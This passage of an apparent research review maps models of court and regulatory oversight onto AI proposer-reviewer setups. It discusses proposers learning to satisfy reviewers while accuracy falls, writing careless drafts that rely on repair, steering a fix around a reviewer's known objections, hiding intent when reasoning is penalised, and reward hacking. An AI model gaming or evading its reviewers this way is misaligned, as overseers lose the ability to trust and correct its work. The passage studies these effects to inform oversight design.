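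A reviewer can also be unusually good at catching a related model's errors. Wang and colleagues cite work by Pinto (2026) in which monitoring models were better at detecting attacks by models from the lineage the monitors had been calibrated on. Their own finding was that shared pretraining brings a small fixed bonus but no extra leverage. To reconcile the two results, they suggest that expertise comes from experience with a model rather than from a common origin. If so, a reviewer with a lot of practice on one proposer's drafts would repair more of them, making a rescue effect more likely.

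Fox and Stephenson also assume that the judge's assessment is never strong enough to justify a bold policy. This assumption often fails for code, because a reviewer that can run tests may have better evidence of whether a program works than the model that wrote it. Suppose the judge in the worked example were right 90% of the time. An incompetent leader who proposed the bold policy and let the judge decide would then improve policy, getting it right 90% of the time instead of the 80% achieved by proposing the safe policy.

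A coding model with such a reviewer might likewise do well to write a quick draft and leave the rest to the tests. The rescue effect becomes more likely, but it may do no harm if running the tests uses few resources. It does harm if the tests miss faults that a careful draft would have avoided.

### Foresight, training and commitment

Leaders in the court model work out in advance how the judge will respond, but a proposer in training doesn't need to, because updates reinforce whatever has earned reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes a related distinction between "weakly strategic" and "strongly strategic" AI systems. A weakly strategic system does well by its stated reward at the expense of what people value, which can happen whenever the two differ. A strongly strategic system might manipulate people or rewrite its own reward function.

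A rescue effect that comes from training requires only weakly strategic behaviour, but the reviewer has to be present during training and its repairs have to affect the reward. The effect would therefore develop gradually and could outlast its cause. Leaders can change their behaviour as soon as a court announces that it will defer to them, while a proposer that has learned to write careless drafts would keep writing them after the developer removed the reviewer.

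An agent with fixed weights could take less care only by using information about the reviewer in its prompt. Malenfant's results make this plausible when the prompt includes every payoff, but real prompts will rarely do that.

Developers can also commit to a rule in advance, such as basing the reward on the draft before any repair, while the judge in the court model can't credibly promise to defer. A developer who looks for a rescue effect should therefore be able to prevent it more easily than a court could.

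### Effort an overseer can't see

The court model is about whether leaders take bad risks. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) instead examine how review changes where a government agency puts its effort. Their overseer could be a court or the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major US regulations. The overseer can only approve or reject a regulation, and sees only some of the agency's work on it. A court, for example, can see whether the agency held hearings and compiled a detailed record, but may be unable to judge the technical analysis.

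The agency wants a good regulation but also wants to avoid effort. The overseer approves the regulation if the visible effort suggests it will probably be better than leaving things as they are. In an invented example, quality is twice the square root of visible effort plus twice the square root of hidden effort. The burden on the agency is the square of its total effort, divided by four, so each extra unit of effort adds more burden than the last.

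| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Quality minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Overseer requires a quality of 4.87 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 4.87 | 0.87 |
| Same requirement, but the overseer sees all effort | 1.48 | 1.48 | 4.87 | 2.67 |

The overseer gets a better regulation, but the agency uses its effort inefficiently. It nearly quadruples its effort on what the overseer can see and cuts its hidden effort by three-quarters. Dividing the same 4 units of effort evenly would have produced a quality of 5.66.

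Review can also prevent worthwhile regulations. Suppose the agency values the existing situation at 1. It would propose the regulation if there were no overseer, because proposing would be worth 3 to it, but it gives up when there is one, because proposing is then worth only 0.87. If the overseer could see all of the effort, the agency would go ahead, and both the agency and the overseer could be better off than with no regulation.

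For the same reason, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson predict that agencies have no incentive to hide their work. If the overseer could see everything, the agency in the example would gain 1.8 points. They recommend giving overseers more expertise and making it easier for agencies to disclose their work, instead of forcing them to.

An agency in this model never proposes a regulation that the overseer would reject. So a low rejection rate is not evidence that a reviewer has little influence. OpenAI's reviewer, for instance, approves almost every action it checks. This could mean the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, or that it has learned which actions the reviewer will approve.

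Researchers have at least partly tested some of these predictions on language models. Wang and colleagues' testbed comes closest to testing the shift towards visible effort, although they don't mention this theory. Proposers learned to supply whatever their reviewer scored highly, while their factual accuracy fell. Answers to ordinary prompts usually improved, which fits the prediction that quality rises overall. But the match with the theory is loose, because the reviewers gave scores and couldn't veto anything, and the study didn't measure effort.

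The evidence on proposals a model never makes is harder to interpret. Proposers under the Llama reviewer mostly stopped answering factual questions, but not because its standard was too demanding. A clean test would raise the standard for acceptance step by step and record when the proposer starts to abstain.

The prediction about disclosure may not apply to training at all. It holds because the overseer can't commit to demanding more than it needs, so an agency that reveals its work doesn't face a higher standard. But a developer can raise the standard at any time. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent, which suggests that a model no longer benefits from openness when the reviewer punishes what it sees.

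Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also assume that visible and hidden effort don't strongly affect each other's value. If careful hidden reasoning makes a program's visible tests much more useful, or the tests make the reasoning much more useful, a reviewer that demands better tests could increase both kinds of effort.

Whether such an overseer helps the public depends on what is wrong with the agency. If the agency shares the public's goals but is lazy, the public does best with an overseer stricter than itself, but not so strict that the agency stops proposing. If the public shares the overseer's goals and the agency's effort is a real loss to the public, a stricter standard doesn't help. In the example, the regulation that only just passes is worth no more to the public than no regulation, and it uses effort worth 4, so leaving the agency alone or banning regulation would be at least as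 good. By analogy, a strict reviewer suits a proposer that only saves tokens the principal would willingly pay for. If the extra tokens cost more than the improvement is worth, the principal should relax the standard or not use the model for that task.

### When review lowers accountability

Patty and Turner (2021), in *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, consider an expert who makes a recommendation that an overseer with different goals can accept or reject. They find that such review sometimes gives the expert an incentive to make "pathological" choices, which can leave the expert less accountable to the overseer than without review. Whether this happens depends on how far the expert's and overseer's goals differ, how important the decision is, and how uncertain the right choice is.

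Suppose a coding model has traced a bug to the payment system, but the reviewer usually rejects changes to payments. The model may then have an incentive to propose a weaker repair elsewhere. The reviewer approves that repair, though it would have rejected it if it had the model's information about the bug.

Turner (2022), in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, compares reviewing an agency's effort with reviewing the content of its policy, and finds that the agency can make full use of its expertise if the overseer reviews only effort. An AI reviewer working this way would check whether the proposer had run the tests and read the relevant files, but would let it choose the repair. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's result suggests that the proposer might then run many visible tests and think less about the problem.

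Ali's experiment can't test Patty and Turner's prediction because the proposer and reviewer had the same task information and the same stated goals, and the proposer had no chance to respond to the review. A suitable experiment would give the proposer information that the reviewer lacks, vary how far their goals differ, and train the proposer on the reviewer's decisions. Patty and Turner would expect pathological choices under some of these conditions but not others.

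### What happens in real institutions

The legal scholars Mark Tushnet and Adrian Vermeule have warned that legislators may pay less attention to constitutional rights because they expect judges to protect them. Tushnet (1999) called the problem "judicial overhang", and Vermeule (2006) described it as moral hazard. Fox and Stephenson model this concern but don't measure how often it is justified.

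The effect of court review on how carefully legislators draft laws would be hard to measure, because a researcher would need to know how they would have drafted the same law without it. Countries with powerful courts also differ from others in many other ways. A legislator who votes for a doubtful law may be relying on the courts, or may think the law is constitutional.

The evidence for posturing itself is also mostly anecdotal. Fox and Stephenson quote critics who see it in US price controls after the 1970s oil crisis and in security laws passed after the September 11 attacks. Fox and Stephenson take no position on whether any of these policies was a mistake.

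Review can also make policymakers too cautious. *The Collateral Consequences of Ex Post Judicial Review* (Gorod, 2013) argues that policymakers sometimes abandon the policy they prefer, or do nothing, because they are unsure whether it is constitutional. This resembles a proposer that abstains more under review. Even if review had no overall effect on how carefully legislators work, some might still be relying on the courts while others had become too cautious.

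Gorod's main argument is that striking down a law may leave a gap, because legislators may have left out other rules that the law made unnecessary. In the court model, by contrast, the earlier policy returns and is usually right. Gorod argues that when the US Supreme Court ended a ban on corporate election spending in *Citizens United* (2010), there were no adequate rules on disclosing that spending, although the Court had suggested that such rules would be constitutional. Vetoing one part of a program can similarly leave other parts relying on something that isn't there. If the proposer's reward falls when this happens, a rescue effect becomes less likely, because rejection no longer returns the proposer to a safe starting point.

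Gorod would prefer courts to advise policymakers before they act, but Ward and Gabel's extension of the court model suggests that earlier review can strengthen the bailout effect.

*Continuity, Change, and Priorities* compares the analyses that accompanied economically significant regulations proposed by US federal agencies in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The quality of these analyses was generally low but varied widely. This is a little surprising if agencies overinvest in what their overseers can see, because OIRA, the White House office that reviews such regulations, pays close attention to cost-benefit analysis. But the study can't test that idea, because the analyses might have been even worse without review and it has no unreviewed regulations for comparison.

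Researchers can use the comparison with courts and regulators to decide what to look for in models, but not to estimate how common or large a rescue effect will be. They can at least run controlled experiments on models, which they can't do with a legislature.

### Arguments over institutional analogies

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers can learn from the economics of contracts. A contract can't specify what should happen in every situation, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

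On this view, a misspecified reward is the normal case, and developers should plan for it. People cope with incomplete contracts partly because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone who agrees to deliver peas next Tuesday understands that a hurricane may excuse them, even if the contract doesn't mention one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can similarly fill gaps in their instructions. A reviewer could fill some of these gaps, much as a third party with better information fills the gaps that some contracts leave deliberately.

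They also acknowledge that a human worker has goals before signing a contract, while the designer sets an AI system's goal and doesn't bargain with it. They answer that a conflict can still arise once training has begun with a reward that differs from what people want. This supports using contract theory to find gaps in a reward, but gives less support to conclusions that depend on bargaining or on a worker's freedom to refuse the job.

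*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) compares correcting a model's outputs one at a time to keeping order in a city that has police but no property rights. Chai argues that developers should instead divide the system into parts that compete for resources, so that each part loses least by behaving well. For example, a part that invented a fact would lose resources because the fact conflicted with another part's stored knowledge.

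Chai calls the comparison with political economy "exact", but the paper contains no experiments, and its mechanism works only if the system detects the conflict and attributes it to the right part. Chai also accepts that institutions can fail. Designers have biases, conditions change, and a system may settle into a bad equilibrium in which every part produces bland, noncommittal answers to avoid trouble. Proposers stopped answering questions in much the same way under Wang and colleagues' Llama reviewer, although that reviewer directly rewarded them for doing so. Chai therefore aims for systems whose faults people can see and correct, and thinks human oversight will always be necessary.

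Researchers who have run experiments make more modest claims. Ali writes that the experiment's review rules "do not reproduce democratic institutions" and that its evidence gate doesn't copy any particular form of political oversight. Wang and colleagues use economics to generate hypotheses and measurements, but make no causal claims about real economies or regulators.

The results show why each borrowed idea needs its own test. Proposers supplied whatever the reviewer rewarded, as economics predicts, but rare large fines worked less well than frequent small ones. Theories of regulation suggest either that a proposer will exploit reviewers from its own model family more easily or that those reviewers' expertise will make them harder to exploit. The reinforcement learning experiments didn't clearly support either prediction.

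Ali's use of political ideas is different because it doesn't depend on models behaving like politicians. Ali takes the distinction between an official's competence and their power and applies it to reviewers. Developers still have to get the numbers needed to choose a rule from their own systems, since no study of courts could provide them.
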